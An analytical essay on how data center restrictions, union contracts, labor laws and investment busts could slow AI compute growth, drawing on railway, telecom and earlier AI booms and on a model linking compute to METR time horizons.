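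The October audit also left out the Texas permit suspension. Just before the election, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) explained in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that SemiAnalysis was already more worried about state governments than about towns. They found that developers had begun building about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 2027 in the 20 leading states. Most of the 62.2 GW they expected nationwide in 2028 had not been started.

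In ten important states, nine of the 20 nominees for governor wanted a pause on new construction and the other 11 wanted conditions. If the candidate who favored a pause won wherever one was running, the states led by supporters of a pause would contain about 30 GW of capacity due in 2028. If the less restrictive candidates won, the total would be 5.7 GW. Pauses therefore depended heavily on who won, but tougher conditions were coming either way.

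After the election, SemiAnalysis moved 5.8 GW of capacity to later dates in its forecast, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). It had expected the United States to add 38 GW in 2027 and 62 GW in 2028. If developers finish sites at a steady pace through each year, about 50 GW would have opened between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the delay affects roughly 12% of that capacity. Some of the delayed projects may be late for reasons other than politics, such as missing equipment.

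In the same revision, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips by 28% for 2028 and by 40% for 2030. It blamed slower revenue growth at the leading labs and scarcer financing more than the delayed buildings. It still expects spending to rise from $758 billion in 2028 to $923 billion in 2030. This is one firm's model, but the firm had spent months arguing that fears of a slowdown were exaggerated, which makes the revision somewhat more credible. The forecast suggests that investors can slow AI scaling more than local governments have so far.

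But permits and financing affect each other. On November 5, two days after the election, an index of chipmakers' shares fell 12.2%, its worst day since March 2020. Meta's president had said that new data centers would be harder to build after the Democrats' gains. A lender who fears that a site may wait a year for permits will ask for more interest or refuse the loan, which can stop a project even in a state that never passes a moratorium.

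### What still gets built

Developers can usually finish data centers they have started building. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) identified 40 campuses, totaling more than 24 GW, in an advanced stage of construction and due in 2027. Most were more than half finished. Sites under construction in Texas include Stargate Frontier (1.8 GW) and Nexus Hubbard (6.4 GW), which is meant mostly for Anthropic. A moratorium on new permits would affect a site under construction only if it still needed a permit, for example for a later phase or a power plant.

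Private power plants help developers avoid long waits for a grid connection and address the complaint that data centers raise everyone's electricity bills. But they also create pollution and noise and, as Oracle found in New Mexico, need gas pipelines and air permits, so developers are exchanging one set of approvals for another.

Moving a project to another state is possible but slow. Getting from buying land to opening a data center can take more than four years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, so a company that loses a site in 2027 would struggle to replace it from scratch before 2030. Hyperscalers can respond faster because they develop many sites at once and can send chips meant for a delayed building to one that is ready. A small developer with a single project can't do that. No published estimate measures how much blocked capacity has moved elsewhere, so we can't tell how common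 relocation is.

Singapore's pause on new data centers mostly moved construction abroad instead of preventing it. The government stopped approving new data centers in 2019, mainly because of their electricity use, and began allowing a few again in 2022. Developers turned to Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, which had very few data centers at the time and has since become one of the largest markets in Southeast Asia.

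The United States would be harder to replace. SemiAnalysis expects the world to add more than 50 GW in 2027, about 38 GW of it in the United States, so other countries would have to double their additions to make up for a loss of 12 GW there. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports that some of these countries also restrict data centers and that electricity shortages delay even more projects. American export controls also limit where companies can send the best chips. Moving projects abroad could therefore offset a few delayed gigawatts, but probably not a long halt across the largest US states.

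Construction delays would matter less if chips became scarcer than buildings to house them, which Eliahou Ontiveros and his coauthors think could happen in 2027. Blocking a data center would then leave the world's compute unchanged, because other sites would be waiting for the same chips.

### Union contracts that limit replacement

Hollywood's writers won some of the first contract terms on generative AI in 2023, after a strike of nearly five months. Under their agreement with the studios, AI can't receive credit as a writer, and text it produces doesn't count as source material. The second rule protects writers' pay, because otherwise a studio could generate a rough script with AI and then pay a writer only the lower fee for a rewrite. Studios also can't force writers to use AI and must tell them if material they receive came from it.

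The contract lets writers use AI with the company's permission and lets companies experiment with it on their own. A less well-known provision limits displacement more directly by setting a minimum number of writers for many television series. A studio has less reason to replace a writer with software if it has to hire the same number of people anyway.

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts won stronger protection against automation in a six-year contract that they ratified in February 2025. The contract prohibits fully automated equipment and lets employers add semi-automated cranes only with agreed staffing. The union had struck for three days in October 2024, and Trump, then president-elect, publicly took its side on automation that December. The dockworkers had leverage that few office workers have, because a port strike quickly disrupts trade across the country.

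Together these contracts cover only tens of thousands of people. Unions represent a small share of private-sector workers. Software developers, accountants and customer-service staff are among the workers most exposed to AI, and they rarely belong to a union. The dockworkers' clauses mostly affect companies that make cranes and port software, and cost AI labs little or nothing in sales.

### Laws and proposed taxes

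No US law appears to prohibit employers in general from replacing workers with AI. The few laws that reserve work for people cover specific jobs. Since January 2026, Illinois has required its community colleges to have humans teach their courses, though instructors can use AI as an aid. An Illinois law from August 2025 prohibits AI from providing therapy. Legislators defended it mainly as protection for patients, but it also protects therapists from cheap competition.

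Even Democrats have resisted broader proposals. In October 2025, California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying on AI alone to discipline or fire people. He had earlier vetoed two bills that would have required a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks. The state's technology industry pays a lot of tax, and governors worry that it might leave.

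Some proposals would only require employers to report how AI affects their jobs. In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that large companies tell the Labor Department how many jobs they had cut or left unfilled because of AI. Layoff counts miss the unfilled jobs. New York had already added a question about automation to the form that employers file before a mass layoff. In the first months, no employer answered yes. Automation may not have caused any of the layoffs, but employers also had little reason to report it if it had.

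China offers more protection in at least some cases. In December 2025, Beijing's labor authorities publicized an arbitration ruling in favor of a worker who had collected map data until the company switched to AI. The arbitrators decided that the company had chosen to adopt AI, so it couldn't treat the change as an outside event that justified dismissal. Employers can still avoid such a rule by not hiring.

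Taxes would discourage companies from replacing workers without forbidding it. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers. Applying it would require deciding which job losses the technology caused, which economists also find difficult. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a simpler tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue that AI companies earn from the use of their models. At that rate, OpenAI and Anthropic would together have paid about $800 million on their third-quarter revenue. OpenAI's share of $300 million would have added little to its losses.

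A change in ordinary business taxes could affect AI scaling more. Since 2025, US companies have been able to deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the year they buy it, instead of over several years. Ending that would leave hyperscalers with less cash for new data centers when their free cash flow is already low. But a legislator who wanted to protect jobs might not think of changing the rule, because it applies to all kinds of machinery.

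### How limits on replacement could reduce AI spending

Rules that protect jobs reduce what AI is worth to an employer. If a worker costs $100,000 a year and an AI service can do the whole job, an employer who can dismiss the worker would pay up to $100,000 a year for the service, while one who must keep the worker would pay only for the additional output. If AI lets the worker do 15% more, that output is worth about $15,000, so an AI company charging $20,000 would have to lower its price by at least a quarter to make the sale.

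If AI instead doubled what the worker could do, the employer would pay $20,000 and keep the worker too. Rules against replacing workers therefore reduce AI sales most where AI can do a job alone but adds little when a person stays, and least where there is plenty of extra work to do, as there may be in software.

Lower sales would then affect compute by changing what lenders and shareholders expect. Suppose new rules cut the two labs' revenue by 10%, or about $11 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. That is only 1.5% of what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026. But investors might expect other governments to adopt the same rules, and could then cut financing by much more than the labs lost in sales.

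The existing rules may not slow AI scaling much, because they cover few workers and the industry is still short of computing power, so capacity that one customer gives up can go to another. An employer can also work around a national law by sending the work to a contractor in a country without one. A rule against layoffs would not hold back new companies that never had a large staff, and they could win customers from older rivals that had to keep their workers. A law that covered most office work in several large economies could have a larger effect, but nothing close to that has passed.

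### How much of this is labor backlash

The writers' and dockworkers' contracts are plainly responses to the fear of losing work. The data center restrictions are harder to classify, because fear for jobs was only one of voters' reasons.

The official texts hardly mention employment. Abbott's audit covered tax breaks, power, water and effects on neighborhoods. Hochul's order directs officials to study the grid, water, air and climate. A measure in Grove City, Ohio, requires voter approval for any development, AI-related or not, that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Hinojosa's main labor demand is that union members build the data centers.

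These texts may understate the role of job fears, though. A zoning board can reject a building because of noise or traffic, but generally not because software running inside it might replace workers elsewhere. Opponents who fear for their jobs therefore have to raise objections that the law recognizes.

Even so, most of these restrictions would probably exist even if nobody feared losing their job to AI. Oracle's pipeline would still have crossed New Mexico's state land, and Texas would still have faced connection requests for almost five times its record electricity demand. Job fears may have brought more people to the meetings and made politicians more willing to act, but the delayed gigawatts shouldn't all count as evidence that job displacement can slow AI.

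The cause also affects how long a restriction lasts. Developers can pay for grid upgrades, use less water or offer households credits on their electricity bills, and some have begun to. Amazon and Google have started to drop the nondisclosure agreements that made local residents suspicious. Barkin and her colleagues expect most such conditions to make projects slower and more expensive without stopping them. A developer has much less to offer someone who opposes a data center because of what AI might do to their job.

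## Historical cases: investment busts and worker resistance

Lenders have only begun to ask AI companies for better terms, and the oldest statewide pause on data centers is less than six months old, so neither is much of a guide to how long a slowdown would last. Older technologies have a longer record. Investors have abandoned railways, telecom networks and earlier kinds of AI, and workers have smashed or bargained over machines that threatened their jobs.

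### Britain's railway mania

British railway companies needed Parliament's permission to build. In 1846 it approved 4,538 miles of new line, up from 91 miles in 1843. Odlyzko (2010) reports in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that investment peaked in 1847 at £43.9 million, more than 7% of GDP. The four largest AI spenders plan to spend the equivalent of a little over 2% of US GDP in 2026.

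Private individuals supplied nearly all the money. Odlyzko estimates that they were counting on railway revenue to rise from £6 million in 1845 to about £60 million by 1850 or 1852. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

| Year | Investment (£ million) | Miles open | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 4.8 | 2,044 | 2,202 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2,441 | 2,499 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 3,945 | 2,129 |
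| 1848 | 33.1 | 5,345 | 1,833 |
| 1852 | 9.7 | 7,336 | 2,045 |
| 1856 | 9.0 | 8,707 | 2,527 |
| 1860 | 10.9 | 10,433 | 2,530 |

Between 1847 and 1852, railway investment fell by 78%, but the network grew by 86%. Companies that had already spent heavily on a line finished it because they preferred a small return to none. Shareholders lost money as a result; Charlotte Brontë's shares in one northern railway fell from £120 to £20.

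Total railway revenue rose every year through the slump, but track mileage grew faster, so revenue per mile did not return to its 1845 level until 1856, nine years after investment peaked. Investment took longer to recover. In separate work, Odlyzko finds that a railway boom in the 1860s was about as large as the mania in real terms, though much smaller relative to the economy.

Investment had recovered much faster after an earlier railway boom. It reached £11 million in 1839, fell by more than half by 1843, and passed its old peak in 1845. The lines from that boom had attracted about as much traffic as their promoters forecast, so people came to see the crash as a mistake. Odlyzko blames this experience for much of the overconfidence that followed. Railway investment in the same country therefore took about six years to recover from one slump and well over a decade to recover from the next,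 and the main difference was whether the new lines had attracted enough customers.

### The telecom bust

US telecom companies laid fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s in the belief that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic would have grown about 65,000-fold in four years. From the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, demand on long-distance networks grew about fourfold. The length of fiber grew fivefold in those years, and better equipment let each strand carry about 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold.

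Telecom capital spending peaked in 2000. According to Lightwave's *Surviving the crunch in capital expenditures*, many companies had noticed the slowdown by then, but two- or three-year contracts committed them to finishing their networks. They completed most of that work in 2001, when spending fell to $77 billion. By 2003, US carriers were spending roughly half as much as in 2000, and two decades later their spending had still not returned to the peak, even before adjusting for inflation.

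Prices collapsed as well. A 10-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 calls cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million in 2001, the Deseret News reported. Analysts at Merrill Lynch estimated that only about 3% of network capacity was in use. In Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts*, they stood by the figure but rejected many of the conclusions others had drawn from it. Such numbers need careful reading, partly because carriers leave spare strands in a cable on purpose. Laser Focus World explains that the fiber is only a small part of the cost, and digging the trench again would cost far more.

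The idle fiber became cheap infrastructure because its builders had lost their money and new owners could buy it at low prices. The network company Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002 owing more than $12 billion, and a Singaporean firm then bought a majority stake for $250 million. An owner who pays so little can profit at prices that would have ruined the builder. Internet use kept growing through the bust, and by the time YouTube launched in 2005, much of the fiber that online video needed was already in the ground.

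### The AI busts of the 1970s and late 1980s

Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, thinks the collapse in AI funding that histories usually describe between 1974 and 1980 never happened. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, he cites the membership of the main professional group for AI researchers, which rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978.

Some AI research did lose government funding. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for a British research council, which had commissioned it to justify ending its support for a lab in Edinburgh. In the United States, Congress restricted DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to work with a military use. But DARPA's funding for the three leading university centers hardly fell, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The agency asked for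 more reports and practical results, and it moved money out of robotics, which hurt robotics labs but was not a general collapse.

The market for expert systems went bust in the late 1980s. Companies had been buying these programs, which applied hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules to a specialist's task. The computer maker DEC said its systems saved more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain them, and few other customers could afford that, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. The leading expert-system companies were losing money and cutting staff by 1987–88.

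Public and private investment moved at different times, so no single figure measures the fall. Federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, so it was still growing after the companies got into trouble. DARPA had already abandoned its flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle, at the end of 1987, and then shifted its computing budget toward tasks such as weather modeling.

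Haigh calls the period that followed a two-decade slump. By 2010, books used the term "artificial intelligence" less than a third as often as at its peak. This measure exaggerates the damage to research, because scientists working on neural networks, the basis of today's models, often described their field as machine learning or pattern recognition. They could continue their research on small budgets, but labs can't train frontier models that way, so a similar loss of funding would interrupt more of today's work.

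The expert-system bust is also a poor guide to how long investors would stay away after a bust today. Expert systems disappointed most of their buyers, and nothing better was ready to replace them. Today's AI companies have large and growing sales, so they are more like the railways, where the technology worked but investors had paid too much for it.

### Chips age faster than track or fiber

A data center built in a boom would be less useful after a long slump than a railway or a fiber cable. Iron rails wore out, but the routes, bridges and tunnels that made up much of a railway's cost remained. With fiber, most technical progress was in the equipment at each end of the cable, so a company could replace that equipment and send far more data through the same strand.

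An AI data center has the opposite mix. If a company with Alphabet's split between equipment and buildings spent $100 billion in a boom and then nothing for six years, the $65 billion of equipment would be near the end of its planned life, while the $35 billion of buildings and power systems would have many years left.

Old chips can become uneconomic even if they still work. Suppose a site has a 100-megawatt power connection, and the computing new chips can do per watt doubles every two years. After six years, new chips could do eight times as much work with the same electricity. If power connections are scarce, the owner would throw out the old chips to free up power for new ones.

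Lisp machines were expensive computers designed for the main AI programming language of the 1980s. Ordinary workstations could soon run the same programs for much less, according to the Good Science Project, and the companies that made Lisp machines collapsed.

The assets that remain useful after a bust therefore depend on how long it lasts. After a year or two, the surviving companies could buy recent chips at low prices, much as telecom companies bought fiber. After six years, they would mostly get buildings and grid connections. These would still be valuable because new sites take years to develop, but companies would have to buy a new generation of chips for the next boom.

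### When rulers block a machine

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in his 2019 book *The Technology Trap* that governments block labor-replacing machines when the people who would lose have political power and rulers fear unrest. For much of history, rulers gained little from new machines and risked riots by allowing them. Queen Elizabeth I refused to grant William Lee a patent for his knitting machine in 1589, reportedly because it would put hand knitters out of work.

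Frey argues that Britain industrialized partly because merchants and manufacturers gained political influence, craft guilds lost it, and governments came to see machines as a source of national strength. If he is right, we should expect workers with little political power to fail to stop a machine even when they frighten the government.

The Luddites fit this prediction well. They were textile workers who began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in 1811, and the attacks spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. Some objected less to machines than to employers who used them to make shoddy goods or cut pay. Yorkshire's cloth finishers had first asked Parliament to enforce old restrictions on machinery, but Parliament repealed them in 1809.

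Ministers feared revolution, with Britain at war with France and bread prices high. They sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York, and the machines stayed in use. Fear of unrest alone did not make the government block the machines, because it had enough troops and most of the workers could not vote.

### The Captain Swing riots

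In August 1830, farm laborers in Kent began destroying threshing machines, which separate grain from the husk. More than 3,000 riots followed across 45 counties, many in the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine let one worker do the work of about five.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys from before the riots to identify where the machines were, then compared 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a machine and 13.6% in those without. After adjusting for population density, the share of farm workers, distance from the first riot and other differences, each extra machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more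 riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

This comparison could understate the machines' effect if farmers avoided buying them where they expected trouble, or overstate it if some other local problem led to both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil, which nobody had chosen. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so they had less reason to buy the machines there. If clay affected riots only through the machines, these soil differences can isolate the machines' effect.

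Other things being equal, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer machines and 0.218 fewer riots than one with none. Dividing 0.218 by 0.034 gives about 6.4 extra riots per machine. Heavy soil did not predict unrest before 1830, which makes it less likely that these parishes were calmer to begin with.

The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is too large to take literally, because the advertisements missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes (11%) appear in the advertisements. If the advertisements captured 11% of machines everywhere, each recorded machine would represent about nine real ones, and the effect would be about 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large. The method would fail if wheat-growing areas were more prone to riot for another reason, such as greater dependence on winter wages. However, heavy soil was unrelated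 to the share of farm workers and to spending on poor relief.

Along with the machines, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium helped cause the riots. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, saying that the question is why the forest was dry, since someone will always throw a match.

The link between machines and riots was weaker where laborers had other ways to earn a living. In the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing town, it was only a third as strong as in the other half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, leaving laborers with little income besides wages. Both results come from the simpler comparison, which doesn't use the soil method, so they are less certain. They suggest that AI would provoke less anger when displaced workers can find other jobs than in a recession.

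The government again used the army. Courts passed 252 death sentences, but the authorities carried out only 19 and transported about 500 people to Australia. The home secretary rebuked the local magistrates who had advised farmers to give up their machines. Frey's account explains the national response well, since farm laborers had no vote, but the magistrates lived near the angry crowds and were more willing to give way.

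The riots may still have slowed mechanization. *Rage Against the Machines*, a 2017 working-paper version of the article, reported in its abstract that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in areas with riots. The published article's abstract leaves this out, so the finding needs more support. If it is correct, Frey's argument has a gap, because a farmer who expects someone to burn his barn may not buy a machine even if the government is on his side.

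### The 1960 dock agreement

Dockworkers on the US West Coast had far more power than the farm laborers, and they used it to get paid for accepting mechanization. Their union's earlier contracts limited the weight of each load and required more men than a job needed. In 1960 the union agreed to give up most of these rules and let employers mechanize. In return, the employers promised to pay about $29 million over five and a half years.

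The money paid for early retirement and a guaranteed minimum income if machines reduced the available work. Employers also agreed not to lay off fully registered dockworkers because of mechanization. Trade grew so quickly in the 1960s that employers hardly had to use the income guarantee. But in 1971 the dockworkers began a strike of more than four months, partly because shipping containers were moving their work to warehouses away from the docks.

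The dockworkers chose compensation, although Frey's argument implies that they would block the machines, since they could close every port on the coast. Compensation was possible because mechanization saved employers much more than the payments cost. Workers with power can therefore choose between stopping a technology and sharing in its profits. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts chose differently in their 2025 contract, which prohibits fully automated equipment.

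A bargain like the one in 1960 would probably do little to slow AI scaling. Employers would buy the technology sooner if workers stopped resisting it, and would pay the workers out of the savings. Few office workers have the leverage to win such terms anyway. The 1960 agreement protected people who already had the job, but left out casual workers and anyone who might have joined later. A similar agreement on AI would leave out young people whom employers never hire because of it.

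### National rivalry

Britain again provides the clearest case of a government overriding resistance in order to compete with other countries. After crowds destroyed cotton machines in Lancashire in 1779, local magistrates resolved that the machines had benefited the country and that destroying them would only send them abroad. Parliament later used the same reasoning when workers asked it for protection. Supporters of AI now make this argument about China.

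Fear of Japan had a different effect on AI in the 1980s, when it prompted governments to fund the field. In 1982 the Japanese government began a large project to build computers that could reason and understand language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who cofounded three AI companies, campaigned for the United States to respond with massive public spending. In 1983 DARPA announced a 10-year, $1 billion program. Britain and the European Community started their own programs.

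These governments had little organized resistance to AI to override, so the episode shows only that rivalry can bring in public money. Rivalry could not make the products useful, and the commercial market collapsed about four years later. DARPA shifted its attention elsewhere even though Japan's project was still running.

The workers who objected to machines in 1779 and 1812 could not vote against the politicians who protected the machines, but American workers today can. A president who argues that the United States must stay ahead of China may persuade Congress to fund data centers, but governors and county officials still have to answer to the people who live near them.

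### How fame distorts the record

People remember these cases because they were dramatic, so they are unrepresentative. Odlyzko notes that histories seldom mention the British railway boom of the 1830s, whose investors eventually did well. Studying only famous crashes therefore leads people to overestimate how long investment usually takes to recover. The supposed AI collapse of the 1970s may be famous because of who wrote about it. Haigh suspects the cuts fell hardest on a few elite labs, whose researchers later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs.

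The usual examples are also skewed toward technologies that recovered after a crash. Writers compare AI with railways and the internet because both eventually transformed the economy, so their recovery is unsurprising.

The famous cases of the Luddites and Captain Swing may also make resistance look more hopeless than it was. Riots that the army crushed left court records and newspaper reports, but an inventor who gave up after an official turned him down may have left no record.

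Some restrictions have lasted a long time without riots. In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land, mainly because of the noise. The ban stood for more than half a century and closed the largest domestic air market to supersonic airliners. Fuel costs and a lack of customers also contributed to their failure.

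## Growth models: how long would a compute slowdown delay AI?

The world's stock of AI chips would probably keep growing through a slump, but more slowly, as Britain's railways did after the mania. To estimate the resulting delay to AI, we need a measure of AI capabilities and a model of how they depend on compute.

### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task the AI can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals first do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then runs each AI six times on every task and fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5, released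 in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the task length at which its curve crossed 50%.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an AI agent takes, which is usually a fraction of the human time. The professionals METR timed start without knowing the code, so someone who worked with it every day could often do a "two-hour" task faster.

From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. Compute grew exponentially too, so the extra compute may have caused much of the gain.

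### The model's two equations

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to the horizon if compute grew more slowly. Their first equation is:

time horizon = F(algorithm quality × training compute)

F is a fixed function. Algorithm quality is a multiplier, so it doubles when a new training method gets the same result from half the compute. The product in the brackets is called effective compute, because better methods have the same effect as more chips.

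The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

yearly improvement ∝ (algorithm quality)^(1−β) × (experimental compute)^λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Experimental compute is the computing power a lab spends testing ideas rather than training the model it will release. λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists use the same equation for technological progress in general.

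The second equation has no term for researchers because Whitfill and his coauthors assume that labs have more ideas than chips to test them on, so the supply of chips determines how fast research moves.

### Why halving compute growth halves progress

Growth here means doublings per year. Halving it turns a year in which compute quadruples into a year in which compute doubles.

Dividing the second equation by algorithm quality gives the percentage growth rate of algorithm quality, which is proportional to (experimental compute)^λ ÷ (algorithm quality)^β. This rate falls when the denominator grows faster than the numerator and rises when it grows more slowly, so within months it settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. An estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95, so algorithms improve almost as fast as experimental compute grows.

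Effective compute then grows at the growth rate of training compute plus the rate of algorithmic progress. If a lab splits its chips between training and experiments in constant proportions, both rates rise and fall with its total research compute.

The last step converts effective compute into time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that each doubling of effective compute lengthens the horizon by about 37% (0.454 doublings). The table applies these estimates to a year in which compute quadruples and a year in which it doubles.

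| | Normal year | Compute growth halved |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of compute | 2 | 1 |
| Doublings of algorithm quality | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| Doublings of effective compute | 3.9 | 1.95 |
| Doublings of time horizon | 1.77 | 0.89 |
| Months per doubling of time horizon | 6.8 | 13.6 |

The values in the first four rows all halve, including the one for algorithms, because the lab has fewer chips to experiment on. The time horizon therefore takes twice as long to double. This result depends on the 0.454 staying constant. Whitfill and his coauthors infer that it does because the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly steady rates in the past, which could not have happened if the link between them had been changing.

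### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Two steady trends could coincide by chance, so the paper includes a separate test. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes, trained with nearly the same methods but very different amounts of compute. Comparing sizes within a family shows the effect of compute when algorithms stay the same. If the 0.454 is constant, plotting doublings of horizon against doublings of compute should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope.

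Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope explained 90.6% of the variation across 30 data points (an R² of 0.906). But the largest models gained less than the line predicted. Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same text, so the large ones had too little data for their size. Adjusting for such mismatches raised the R² to 0.949.

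This is modest support for the model, because it comes from only two families of AI models and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They measured the Llama horizons directly, but less carefully than METR usually does. The test also can't confirm the second equation, because the researchers deliberately compared AI models with the same algorithms.

Some flattening remained after the adjustment, and a gentle curve (R² of 0.972) fits slightly better than a line. If the curve is right, each gain in the horizon needs more compute than the last, and a slowdown would cause a longer delay than the main model implies.

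### The forecast of a four-year delay

For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under those projections, compute keeps growing at about its old rate until around 2028 and then slows. The researchers assumed that growth would stay at the 2029–30 rate after 2030.

AI would then reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute kept to its old trend. It would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years late. For one-week tasks, the delay in reaching 50% reliability would be only two years, or seven if the curve is right.

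A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. If progress ran at half speed from 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would arrive in 2030, one year late, and one due in 2032 would arrive in 2036, four years late.

### How the 2025 inputs have aged

AI has since improved faster than the paper assumed. METR's time horizon doubled every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, according to ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). By November 2026, the doubling time on METR's plot was four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Forecasters who expected a speedup still guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best time horizon would reach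 about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, METR already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The model can explain this speedup only if compute grew faster too. Doubling every four months is eightfold growth in a year, which would require research compute to grow about tenfold a year on the paper's estimates. The four largest spenders are raising their capital spending by less than 80% in 2026. The labs' own compute may have grown faster, because they have had more money to spend. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts revenue growth at the frontier companies at 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized eightfold in early 2026. But tenfold growth in research compute would still be surprising, so better methods probably caused part of the speedup. Newsroom America attributes much of the recent progress in coding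 and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which an AI model practices tasks and earns rewards for success.

If progress continues at the new pace of one doubling every four months, the paper's most striking forecast may not come true. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings above the 12 hours of Opus 4.6. Models would reach that level in about May 2027, before the slowdown that the forecast expects in 2028. The slowdown would still delay later milestones.

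Data from real work suggest that AI's time horizon is much shorter than METR-style extrapolations predict. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares these extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If the internal data are the better guide, the horizon must still double nearly ten times before AI can reliably do a month of ordinary research work, and a slowdown in 2028 could delay most of those doublings.

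Delays are easier to estimate than dates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size would move a forecast date by about five months.

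Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the old seven-month trend came from that easier range, which weakens the claim that progress was steady. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. Its November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that AI's research abilities are getting harder to measure.

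The spending projections look less reliable than they did in 2025, because OpenAI's revenue is now about 20% below its internal expectations. In SemiAnalysis's November forecast, worldwide spending on AI chips grows by only about 10% a year from 2028 to 2030. If each dollar also buys 40% more computing every year, purchases of compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.4-fold at the 72% spending growth that Epoch AI measured up to 2025. Purchases would then double almost exactly half as often. One well-informed firm therefore already expects something close to a halving of compute growth, even without a crash or a moratorium.

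### Slower growth compared with a one-year building freeze

An eightfold gain is three doublings, for example from a 12-hour horizon to a 96-hour one (a little over two working weeks). The table shows how long that gain takes in the core model if compute growth halves and stays halved.

| | Seven-month doubling time | Four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal compute growth | 21 months | 12 months |
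| Compute growth halved | 42 months | 24 months |
| Delay | 21 months | 12 months |

At the faster pace the delay is shorter, because AI spends less time under the slowdown before it reaches the milestone.

A temporary slowdown works differently. If compute growth halves for two years and then returns to normal, AI ends up one year behind, and it stays one year behind at any doubling time and for any later milestone. The delay is the length of the slowdown times the share of growth lost. (A lab that could catch up quickly afterwards would lose less.)

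By that rule, a one-year freeze on new construction can cause a delay of at most a year, and that delay builds up slowly. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and normally doubles it every year. When the freeze starts, builders have already begun three-quarters of the sites due in year 1, the share SemiAnalysis found for 2027 in the leading states, and a quarter of those due in year 2. They finish these on time, and every other site opens a year late.

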